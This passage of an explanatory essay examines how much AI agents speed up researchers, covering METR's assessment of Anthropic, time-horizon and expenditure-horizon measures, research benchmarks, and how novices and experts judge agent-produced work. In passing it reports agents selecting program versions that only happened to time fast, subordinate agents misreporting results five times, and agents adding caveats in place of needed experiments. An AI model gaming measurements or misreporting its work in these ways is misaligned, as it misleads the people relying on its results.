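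METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from people using AI as an assistant, not from agents doing research by themselves.

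Other researchers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. The report adds that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

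Even if the 1.9 is exactly right, it measures the change in a company's pace, which doesn't directly give any researcher's uplift. The pace also depends on how many people the company employs, how much computing power they have for experiments and how many good ideas remain to be found. The figure compares two periods, and there is no measurement of Anthropic's pace in the second period without AI.

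To get from the company's pace to individual uplift, one has to assume how progress responds to research labour. Suppose that AI multiplies the effective labour of every researcher by U, that the pace of progress rises by a factor of U^λ, and that nothing else changes. Then

U = 1.9^(1/λ)

If progress is proportional to labour (λ = 1), the uplift is 1.9. If progress grows only with the square root of labour (λ = 0.5), because experiments still have to wait for computers, the uplift is 3.6. An uplift of 12 would require a λ of about 0.26, so the staff's estimate and METR's are compatible if extra labour adds very little progress. The estimates also cover different periods, since staff were describing the newest model, which they could not have used for most of the year METR measured.

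If AI caused only 60% of the acceleration, it raised the pace by a factor of 1.54 instead of 1.9. With λ at 0.5, the implied uplift falls from 3.6 to 2.4, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because both calculations depend heavily on their assumptions.

### Applying the results to other sciences

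None of these measurements concerns a chemist or an ecologist at work. For them, the share of the job that happens at a computer may matter more than how fast the agent is. Suppose a chemist used to spend 40% of her time on calculations, code and writing, and 60% in the laboratory. If an agent makes the computer work three times faster and she does the same mix of work, her overall speed-up is

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 1.4

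If an agent makes the computer work 12 times faster, she works only 1.6 times faster overall, and even an agent that did that work instantly could not raise this above 1.7. The dispute over whether AI researchers gain a factor of 2 or 12 would then matter little to her.

Slow feedback could reduce the gain further. A programmer can often find an agent's mistake by running the code, while the chemist may need a week in the laboratory to learn that a proposed reaction doesn't work. The agent saves her an afternoon of planning, but testing one bad plan can take longer than that.

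However, METR's developers were experts at exactly the work the AI was helping with. Many scientists are much less skilled at programming than at their own subject. A chemist analyzing data with an agent is closer to the accountant than to METR's developers, so the agent may help her more than it helped people who had spent years on the same software.

Controlled trials could measure this directly by giving chemists the same unfamiliar dataset with or without an agent and having other chemists grade the analyses. Time in the laboratory would need to be measured separately, over weeks or months, because a faster analysis does not always mean the next experiment starts sooner. Schwartz's physics project gives some idea of what an expert can gain outside AI research, but it involved no laboratory work.

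### Whether novices or experts gain more

The answer depends partly on whether gains are measured in marks or in acceptable papers. In the skylark example, the agent raised the accountant's mark by 35 points and the ecologist's by 5. But if the editor requires 70 points, the accountant's paper is still rejected at 55, and the ecologist's would have been accepted without help. If the agent also lets the ecologist finish in one week instead of four, she can produce four acceptable papers in the time she needed for one, while the accountant still produces none.

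People who expect experts to benefit first can point to the agents' error rate. Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time and that two attempts are independent. Somebody who can recognise a correct result will have one after two attempts 71% of the time (1 − 0.54²), while somebody who has to pick between the attempts blindly will be right only 46% of the time. An expert can also do the task herself when both attempts fail.

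Experts also know what to ask for. OpenAI's research staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. Staff considered themselves better than AI at choosing which directions to pursue, but one doubted that this advantage would last long.

Experts also have better access to AI, at least in AI research. The Anthropic staff who reported the twelvefold gain were using a model that nobody outside the company could buy. Few amateurs could afford the $2,400 a day that the median OpenAI researcher uses. If the gains at Anthropic are real, they also lead to better models for everyone else sooner, so expert uplift in AI research can increase uplift in other fields.

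One reason to pay attention to novices is that experts have less to gain from AI on familiar work. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well and worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. The novices in Zhang's study started at 5% accuracy and more than tripled it with models from the same year. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the two groups can't be compared fairly, but the results are consistent with the idea that AI helps people most with work they know little about.

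More reliable agents would also make an expert's ability to catch errors less valuable. If the agent in the skylark example improved from 60 points to 90, people could submit its work unchanged and score 90. The accountant would then gain 70 points over her unaided 20, and the ecologist would gain 15 over her unaided 75. The accountant's paper would pass the editor's threshold even though she could not judge it herself.

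There are also far more novices than experts. Suppose a field has 10,000 trained researchers who each write one acceptable paper a year, and an agent raises their output by half. That adds 5,000 papers a year. If ten million educated people outside the field have the same agent, and one in a thousand uses it to produce an acceptable paper each year, they add 10,000. If one in ten thousand does, they add 1,000. A trial with a hundred people per group would be too small to distinguish these two rates from each other or from zero.

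Total output may be the wrong measure, though. A specialist's extra paper may answer a question nobody else could have answered, while most of the novices' papers may be competent but unimportant. For dangerous work, helping novices can matter more, because one additional capable person may be enough to cause harm. But experts start much closer to the most dangerous capabilities, and the AI companies' thresholds cover both groups. The Boston laboratory trial gives some reason to worry less about novices, since most participants failed with or without a model, though those who had one could use it only for advice.

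The two sides disagree mainly about how much of an agent's output will still need an expert's correction, and for how long. A trial could test this by randomly assigning both novices and trained researchers to work with or without the same agent, on whole projects and with the same time limit. Graders who don't know who produced what would decide which results are acceptable. The difference in uplift is then

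(assisted experts − unassisted experts) − (assisted novices − unassisted novices)

where each term is the share of people with acceptable work, or the number of acceptable results per person if the time allows for several. The second measure is important because experts who nearly always succeed can't raise their success rate much.

This trial would be expensive. The formula combines four uncertain averages instead of two, so detecting a given difference in uplift takes about four times as many people as detecting an uplift of the same size in one group. If 200 people are enough for a simple trial, this one needs about 800. Half must be trained researchers, some of whom may refuse to work without AI.

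METR's model-against-model design could reduce the cost by dropping the unassisted groups. Experimenters would give novices and experts either an older or a newer agent and compare how much better each group did with the newer one. If the gap between novices and experts was smaller with the newer agent, training would be giving less of an advantage on those projects.

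## What an agent working alone shows about uplift

A trial that compares novices with experts needs hundreds of participants. Testing an agent by itself needs none, so agents working alone produce most of the published scores. People often use those scores to argue about novices:

1. An agent working alone completes a research task.
2. A novice can give the agent that task.
3. The novice has the same harness and budget.
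4. The novice can recognise a successful result.
5. Therefore, the novice can now do the research.

A professional might not accept the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives agents real faults in open-source software to repair, then tests the repairs. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes index, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' repairs that pass the tests.

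A novice may also give the agent a different task than a benchmark designer would. The designer might ask for the effect of mowing dates on skylark counts, allowing for the move from dawn to mid-morning counts in 2009, while the accountant would ask why the skylarks are disappearing. The designer's wording already contains ecological judgement that the accountant doesn't have.

Budgets differ too. In one METR experiment, agents had continuous access to four servers of high-end chips and spent around $10,000 per run on a single problem, which someone with an ordinary monthly subscription can't repeat.

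The same experiment shows how random variation can be mistaken for success. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make a program steadily faster. When METR re-ran their final versions, the gains disappeared, because the agents had only been picking versions that happened to run fast when timed. A novice who didn't know to repeat the measurements would have reported an improvement.

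Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about what the accountant can do with the agent. Her uplift is smaller if a student at the nearest university would have done the analysis for her anyway.

### From the solo score to the assisted score

A rough formula combines these conditions. Let s be the agent's solo success rate and q the chance that the person sets the task properly. Let k be the chance that she keeps a correct result instead of rejecting or spoiling it, and r the chance that she turns a failed run into a success. Then

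assisted success rate = q × [s × k + (1 − s) × r]

Suppose a novice has q = 0.8, k = 0.9 and r = 0.1, while an expert has q = 1, k = 0.98 and r = 0.5. All these values are invented.

| Agent alone | Novice with agent | Expert with agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 60% |
| 60% | 46% | 79% |
| 95% | 69% | 96% |

For this novice, the agent's solo score slightly understates what she can achieve with a weak agent and greatly overstates what she can achieve with a strong one. Her score with the agent matches its solo score at about 22%. The expert outperforms the agent until its solo score reaches about 96%. Even with a perfect agent, the novice would score only 72%, because the rest of the time she would ask for the wrong thing or lose a right answer.

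The biology study by Zhang and colleagues loosely fits this pattern. Novices clearly beat the models only on the test where the models did worst, and they scored well below the best model on two tests where that model did much better.

Rescuing a stuck agent sometimes takes expertise, as when Schwartz found the wrong formula in Claude's physics paper, but anybody can tell an agent to carry on if it stops with half its time left. A non-expert can just as easily overrule a right answer. If the agent correctly finds that mowing dates made no difference, the accountant, who is sure she has watched the birds leave, might tell it to keep trying other statistical models until an effect appears.

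### Research with the answer removed

In *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan test whether an agent can do AI research by giving it problems that people have already solved and hiding the solutions. They chose five papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. From each, they kept the data, the scoring program and the baselines (older methods that the paper had used for comparison), but removed the new method. The agent has to come up with its own method, test it and beat the baselines.

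In one task, the agent has to develop a better way to split materials-science text into the pieces a language model reads. It gets working versions of the older methods and a table with blanks for its own results. Runs last 12 to 24 hours on a single graphics chip and cost about $10 to $20 in model use.

The human reference is the score the paper's authors achieved, which Garikaparthi and colleagues treat as a soft upper limit. It is a demanding standard, but it doesn't measure what people can do under the same conditions as the agent, because the authors had no 24-hour deadline.

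An agent using GPT-5 made three runs on each task. It beat the baselines in one run out of 15, by 11.5%, and completed an average of 26.5% of the benchmark's 39 sub-tasks. The successful run was on a task about explaining predictions from data that change over time, and it also beat the authors' method. One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. That range assumes all 15 runs were independent, but runs on the same task are not.

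Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between occasional success and reliability. All three models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well agents available at the end of 2026 perform.

The agent's failures are more useful for thinking about uplift. It was impatient, managed its time and resources badly, and relied too heavily on weak hypotheses. A novice could correct the impatience but would need training to recognise a weak hypothesis. Extra time alone might not have helped, since scores levelled off after about nine hours.

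ResearchGym also makes success easy to recognise, because the agent can call the scoring program during a run to find out whether a change has helped. The skylark data have no comparable check.

*RE-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark of seven AI research engineering problems, has a better human baseline. It includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution. An evaluator can therefore compare an agent with a range of experts who had the same problem and time limit.

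Another approach uses human graders instead of a scoring program. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. Agents using Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

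Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have spent months on one answer may judge a different one too harshly. But the test measures whether a specialist would accept the work, which ResearchGym does not. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology post about the same study, argues that existing benchmarks are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results.

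### The expenditure horizon

In RE-Bench, agents did better than people on small time budgets and worse on large ones, so the result depends on the time limit the evaluator sets. METR (2026) turns this into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a skilled person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more for the same money.

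METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, or very roughly $2,500. If A(x) is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves for x dollars, its horizon is the budget at which

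A(x) = x / 2,500

METR started six agent runs from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, so a 1% improvement saves less than a second. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At $3,300, the best agent had gained about 1.3%, the same as a person would be expected to gain with that budget. Over their whole runs, GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge, but considered most of them small adjustments of settings.

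If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, running it twice would not double the gain. In METR's comparison to apple picking, an agent that can't reach the higher branches finds little on a second pass, while a person can keep climbing.

Suppose an agent gains 1% and then stops improving. If a person would charge $2,500 for the same gain, the agent's horizon is $2,500, whether it spent $500 or $2,000. The saving over hiring a person is $2,000 in the first case and $500 in the second. METR therefore expects a more efficient harness to make agents much cheaper without moving their horizons much. Experiments, rather than the model itself, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The horizon depends more on the price of human work. If a 1% gain really took $5,000 of labour, the same agent's horizon would double.

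The expenditure horizon compares the agent with a specialist. A novice who can't optimise code would make no improvement on her own, so any real improvement from the agent is uplift over working unaided. But she could instead spend the $3,300 on 22 hours of a specialist's time and expect the same 1.3% improvement. If she would otherwise have hired the specialist, the agent adds nothing at that budget.

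The estimates apply only to agents working alone. METR expects that people who use agents well could do better than either people or agents alone, but it has not measured this. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so horizons may already be longer. If an agent's returns kept up with a person's as the budget grew, the two curves would never cross and the agent would have no horizon.

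### Autonomous analyses in particle physics

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) makes a bold claim about autonomy in another science. An analysis in this field normally takes years. Physicists decide which particle collisions to keep, estimate how many of those only resemble the ones they are looking for, and work out the uncertainties. They then look at the real data in the region that matters, a step called unblinding. They wait until this point so that nobody can adjust the analysis to get the result they want.

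In the June 2026 version, agents using Claude Code and Opus 4.8 went through all these stages with archived public data from CERN and drafted the papers. One analysis repeated an established measurement of Higgs bosons decaying into pairs of tau particles. Another made the first measurement in electron–positron collisions of the Lund plane, a map of how sprays of particles branch.

The prompts were short, such as a request to measure how often Z bosons produce certain particles. But people supplied a good deal more:

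- the recorded data and simulations
- a methodology that sets out the stages of an analysis
- the field's conventions on tools, plots and standard sources of uncertainty
- rules for what each agent receives and hands over
- several levels of review by other agents, modelled on the review inside a large physics collaboration
- approval at the unblinding step

Moreno and colleagues compare the methodology and conventions to what a research group gives a new student. A novice who obtained the whole framework would get the same help, and could copy a one-sentence prompt. The unblinding step would be harder, because she could approve it but would have no basis for judging whether the analysis was ready.

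The claim is also more limited than the title suggests. Moreno and colleagues present the analyses mainly as demonstrations of what agents can do, and checked only two of them more closely for correctness. They judge that an expert reviewing the reports quickly typically can't tell them from a junior graduate student's. They want specialists to check everything thoroughly before anyone treats it as a scientific result. They describe the analyses as single-run demonstrations, so there is no success rate to use as s in the formula.

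Other work in the field gives people a larger role. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), an agent measured the shape of collisions in similar archived data, but physicists gave it detailed feedback after each attempt. Moreno and colleagues also cite Collider-Bench, which tests agents on reproducing published searches for new particles. No agent reliably beat a baseline with a physicist in the loop. According to *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), from November, it is still unknown how reliably an agent can reconstruct and extend a complete analysis.

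### Measuring agents by the length of the task

METR's best-known measure puts agents on a scale of human working time. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, runs the agent on all of them, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

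GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of around 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A 16-hour horizon at 50% success means that the agent would fail about half the time on tasks of that length, so people can't hand over two days' work and expect to get it back finished. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar has nothing to do with reliability. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon drops to four hours at 80% success. Those two horizons fit a curve with β = 1, which would give a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes.

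A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks close to its time horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only with the tasks that had mixed results, and a novice doesn't know which kind of task she has.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

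To measure an agent's horizon, evaluators need some tasks that it can complete and some that it can't. METR is running out of tasks that agents can't complete. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, the set had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

With so few hard tasks left, the result also depends more on how METR fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

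Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR has paid people $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses, to attempt its tasks. At $75 an hour, three attempts at a 40-hour task cost $9,000, and 30 such tasks cost $270,000. The real cost would be higher, because METR uses only the successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes. By the time the new tasks are ready, models may already be able to do them.

Measuring horizons at higher reliability takes even more tasks. In a January reply to critics, published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Nearly all of them would also have to be free of errors. If mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

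It is also unclear what a very long task should look like, because work that takes months usually involves other people. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. To complete a three-year project, the agent might need the feedback that an employee gets from a manager, or it might need none. METR's current tasks can't distinguish these two cases or provide values for q, k or r, because none of them include a conversation with a person.

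Some forecasters avoid the problem by estimating horizons from other benchmarks. Among models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

METR's caution about that index applies to such estimates. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged in its November assessment of Anthropic that the index measures easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

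### Tidy tasks and machine scoring

The main criticism of time horizons is that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself listed. In METR's tasks, a computer must be able to score the result, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment doesn't change while the agent works. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they shared the awkward features of real work. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is no longer a guide to what agents can do.

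Witkin also criticises the human times. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and got around three successful attempts per task. Paying them by the hour gave them a reason to work slowly, although METR also paid bonuses for speed. About a third of the task groups he could check also had solutions online, which models may have seen in training.

Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, accepts many of the general criticisms. He thinks it is very hard to write computer-marked tasks that don't overestimate how well models do in the real world, because AI companies train models extensively on such tasks. Horizons also differ between fields. For tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

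Kwa defends the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months. METR's shortest and longest tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so random errors in the human times hardly affect the trend. The same reasoning applies to part of Witkin's point about pay. If hourly pay made everyone 30% slower, every horizon would be 30% too long and the doubling time would stay the same.

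This defence works only if the error is similar for short and long tasks. Kwa acknowledges a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times. A consistent mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The level of the horizon is harder to defend, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to hand a project to an agent. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when they are graded on the whole result rather than only on what a computer can check. Naam calculates from internal company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

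Part of that gap arises because METR bases its human times on skilled people who are new to the project, and a specialist who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as 16 hours might therefore take such a specialist less than two. The remaining factor of three or four could reflect messier work, stricter standards or differences in what staff ask agents to do.

Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, which would make the trend misleading as well as the level. The evidence for this is only a few months of OpenAI's records, in which a shift towards harder tasks could hide progress. Giving successive models the same set of real projects, with specialists grading the finished work, would show whether the gap is growing. Naam credits METR with understanding the difference between benchmarks and real work and with trying to improve its measurements,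 including in a November 2026 report.

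## Whether a non-expert can judge the result

An agent may enable a novice to produce a plausible result but not to tell whether it is right. The accountant receives a finished paper on skylarks and has to decide whether to send it to the journal, but the figures will look much the same whether or not the analysis is sound.

### Accepting right and wrong results

Suppose that an agent's results are right 70% of the time. A novice reads each one and accepts 90% of the right results and 60% of the wrong ones. An expert accepts 95% of the right results and 10% of the wrong ones. (These rates are invented.) Out of every 100 results, they accept:

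| Reader | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63 | 18 | 78% |
| Expert | 66.5 | 3 | 96% |

The novice accepts nearly as many correct results as the expert, but six times as many wrong ones. If she had accepted everything, 70% of the results she accepted would have been correct. Her review raises that to only 78%, and she rejects seven correct results.

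More generally, let p be the agent's chance of being right, a the share of right results that a reader accepts and b the share of wrong results. The odds that an accepted result is right are

[p / (1 − p)] × (a / b)

The factor a / b measures how well the reader can judge the result. It is 1.5 for this novice and 9.5 for this expert. For someone who can't tell right results from wrong ones, it is 1 however strict she is, because being stricter lowers a and b equally.

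The next table repeats the calculation for worse and better agents. Its last two columns give the chance that five accepted results are all correct, if the errors are independent.

| Agent is right | One result, novice | One result, expert | Five results, novice | Five results, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 8% | 61% |
| 70% | 78% | 96% | 28% | 80% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 70% | 94% |
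| 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 97% | 99.5% |

For a single result, the expert's lead over the non-expert falls from 18 points to 6 as the agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. But most research builds each result on earlier ones, and over five results the expert's lead with the 90% agent is 24 points. The expert's judgement adds little only when the agent is right 99% of the time.

Errors in a real project are not independent. A wrong result may be exposed when it contradicts a later one, or it may invalidate everything after it, as the wrong formula at the start of Schwartz's physics paper did.

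Better agents may also make mistakes that are harder to see. Suppose the agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but its remaining errors are so subtle that the expert now accepts 40% of them instead of 10%. About 96% of the results she accepts are right, the same as before.

In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored well below the best model working alone on two tests. This is some indirect evidence that novices judge results poorly.

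### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows that AI agents can complete a research paper that still falls short. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave each agent six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for graphics chips. The agents reviewed the literature, debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. A person had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Researchers who had worked on the same questions scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

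The first paper was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. Its reviewer, David Africa, found the choice of experiments bizarre. The agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and one of its measures may have been circular.

The second paper was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example". Both reviewers also struggled to work out what mattered because the writing was dense.

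A novice could easily have missed these faults. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught each case. Both papers would therefore have passed checks on honesty and reproducibility. The reviewers rejected them because they had too little evidence for their conclusions, and a novice would need some idea of how much evidence researchers in the field expect to recognise that.

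The agents also had automated reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper. This subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the experts' objections, but it mixed them with minor ones, and its verdicts were usually milder than the experts'. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed.

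A novice who read those reviews would at least have learned that the paper wasn't ready, so b in the formula was low. The value of a is unknown, however, because both papers were bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they therefore can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

A different tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight. *ScientistTwo* (2026) relies partly on the same tool to claim that its system writes expert-level papers. The tool rated 72.1% of the system's papers as meeting a high standard for acceptance, while no competing system passed. That suggests the system improves on its competitors, but approval from a lenient automated reviewer is weak evidence that specialists would agree.

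The rejections are limited as evidence because the sample was small and the reviewers were attached to their own answers. Both papers were also in AI research, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this bias. The team released the reviews and much of the other material so that outsiders could check its interpretation.

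Ordinary peer review would not have settled the matter either. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

The accountant's acceptance letter is therefore weak evidence for her conclusion about skylarks. Agents also make it easy to keep submitting. If a flawed paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance at each journal, submitting it to up to five journals in turn gives it a 67% chance of being accepted (1 − 0.8⁵).

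### Errors that the text does not reveal

A specialist could find the faults in those two papers by reading them, but other errors are visible only in the code. In November 2026, more than 40 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions published a study of 936 AI agents. The agents had produced 936 research papers in 12 weeks, on topics such as the training and inner workings of language models. According to Times Higher Education, people chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses.

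In a blind comparison with recent preprints by people, the agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour, clarity, detail for reproducing the work and matching claims to the evidence. The human papers scored higher on novelty and significance, and 89% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

Language models rated novelty and significance from the text, so those ratings may reflect the models' taste as well as the papers' quality. The higher marks for rigour also need caution, because a paper can describe a careful method that its code does not carry out. When evaluation relied on the text alone, agents overlooked errors in experimental code and overstated null findings (failures to find an effect). In the last week, one of the laboratories set up its own journal, where running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers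 had missed when they read only the text.

The agents corrected some of their own mistakes, routinely retracting preliminary claims in public, including a study's headline result in one case. But the researchers found that discussion among agents did not by itself ensure rigour.

A field report by OpenAI and academic partners shows that running the code is not always enough either. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises the report's eight projects, mostly in biology, in which research groups used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific programs. One project combined 15 quality-control tools and cut the running time on a large dataset from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. In general, people set the goals and tests, agents wrote the code, and much of the work shifted to checking it.

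The rewrite of the statistics package bayesm ran two to twenty times faster than the original, but the first versions of two advanced methods had errors that barely showed in the output. In one method, the agent had used the reciprocal of a control parameter, so a setting of 4 would have acted as 0.25.

A separate bug got past tests that compared the program's results with existing ones. The researchers found it only by calibration, which works as follows:

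1. Choose true values for the quantities that the program is supposed to estimate.
2. Generate an artificial dataset from those values.
3. Run the program on the dataset and record where the true value ranks among its estimates.
4. Repeat thousands of times and check that the ranks are spread evenly.

With the bug, the ranks leaned to one side. After the repair they were roughly even.

A novice could ask an agent to run the same kind of test, but she might not know it exists, and it would cover only what she thought to simulate. Suppose the accountant has the agent generate artificial skylark counts with a known effect of mowing. If those counts leave out the 2009 change in counting time from dawn to mid-morning, the program will pass the test and still attribute the effect of that change to mowing.

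Philip Ewels, who led the project on quality-control tools, never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built an independent set of tests. He described agents as confidently wrong "in ways that are easy to miss". The field report collects recollections from people involved in finished projects. It is explicitly not representative, so it can't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that people who knew these programs well needed special tests to find some of the errors.

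### An expert in somebody else's field

Many researchers who use agents are neither novices nor experts at the task, because they trained in another science. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Claude found uses for BootLoops, a toolkit he had built for exact calculations, in more than a dozen fields outside physics, including ecology.

The ecology project tested the neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell proposed in 2001. As The Atlantic's *A New Explanation for One of Ecology’s Most Debated Ideas* (2023) explains, the theory leaves out all differences between species and assumes that chance determines which individuals replace which. It still reproduces key features of the forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where ecologists began counting every tree on a large plot more than four decades ago.

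In 2005, Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing the neutral theory against such counts, but solving it for large datasets took too much computation. With BootLoops, Schwartz and Claude could apply it to the data from Panama. Zinner (2026) reports in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that the calculation indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist and expert on the theory. O'Dwyer was impressed by the calculation but predicted that the result would "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", who had already observed, less precisely, that chance alone was too slow to explain the changes. He suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and using the remainder to study competition, selection and differences between species. The two then built a model on that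 idea.

Schwartz, a professor with decades of experience in calculation, had misjudged how much the number mattered to ecologists, though O'Dwyer did not object that it was wrong. Claude did not help him judge this because it tended to favour old, much-cited debates. In almost every other project outside physics, the result was also technically correct but became interesting only after a specialist had redirected it.

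O'Dwyer's reaction comes from Schwartz's own account, which Anthropic published while Schwartz was a visiting researcher there. The ecology model is described in one of 36 manuscripts across 18 fields, all still being verified, so the results haven't been confirmed either.

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, Schwartz concedes that he knows enough to check what Claude tells him about physics, but that outside it he mostly goes along with whatever Claude claims. In the formula, a reader who agrees with everything has a / b = 1. If Schwartz had relied only on his own judgement in ecology, he might have done no better than the hypothetical novice, whose a / b is 1.5.

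He did better because he consulted O'Dwyer. The accountant could write to an ecologist too, but then part of the result would be due to the ecologist's help.

### Checks that need less expertise

A novice may not need an expert's judgement if something else can check the result. How well this works depends on the kind of research.

Mathematics is the field where a non-expert can most easily judge the result. A mathematician or an agent can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant then verifies every step. The novice doesn't have to follow the argument, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the novice thinks it means, because the program would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Schwartz notes that in most of science, unlike in mathematics, researchers can't state the problem completely or check the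 answer absolutely.

Some calculations are hard to do, but their answers must have certain known properties. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel, a former physicist, describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his old field that seemed to require too much computation. The task was to calculate, to nine loops, how particles scatter in a simplified theory of particle physics. Each loop is a further level of correction.

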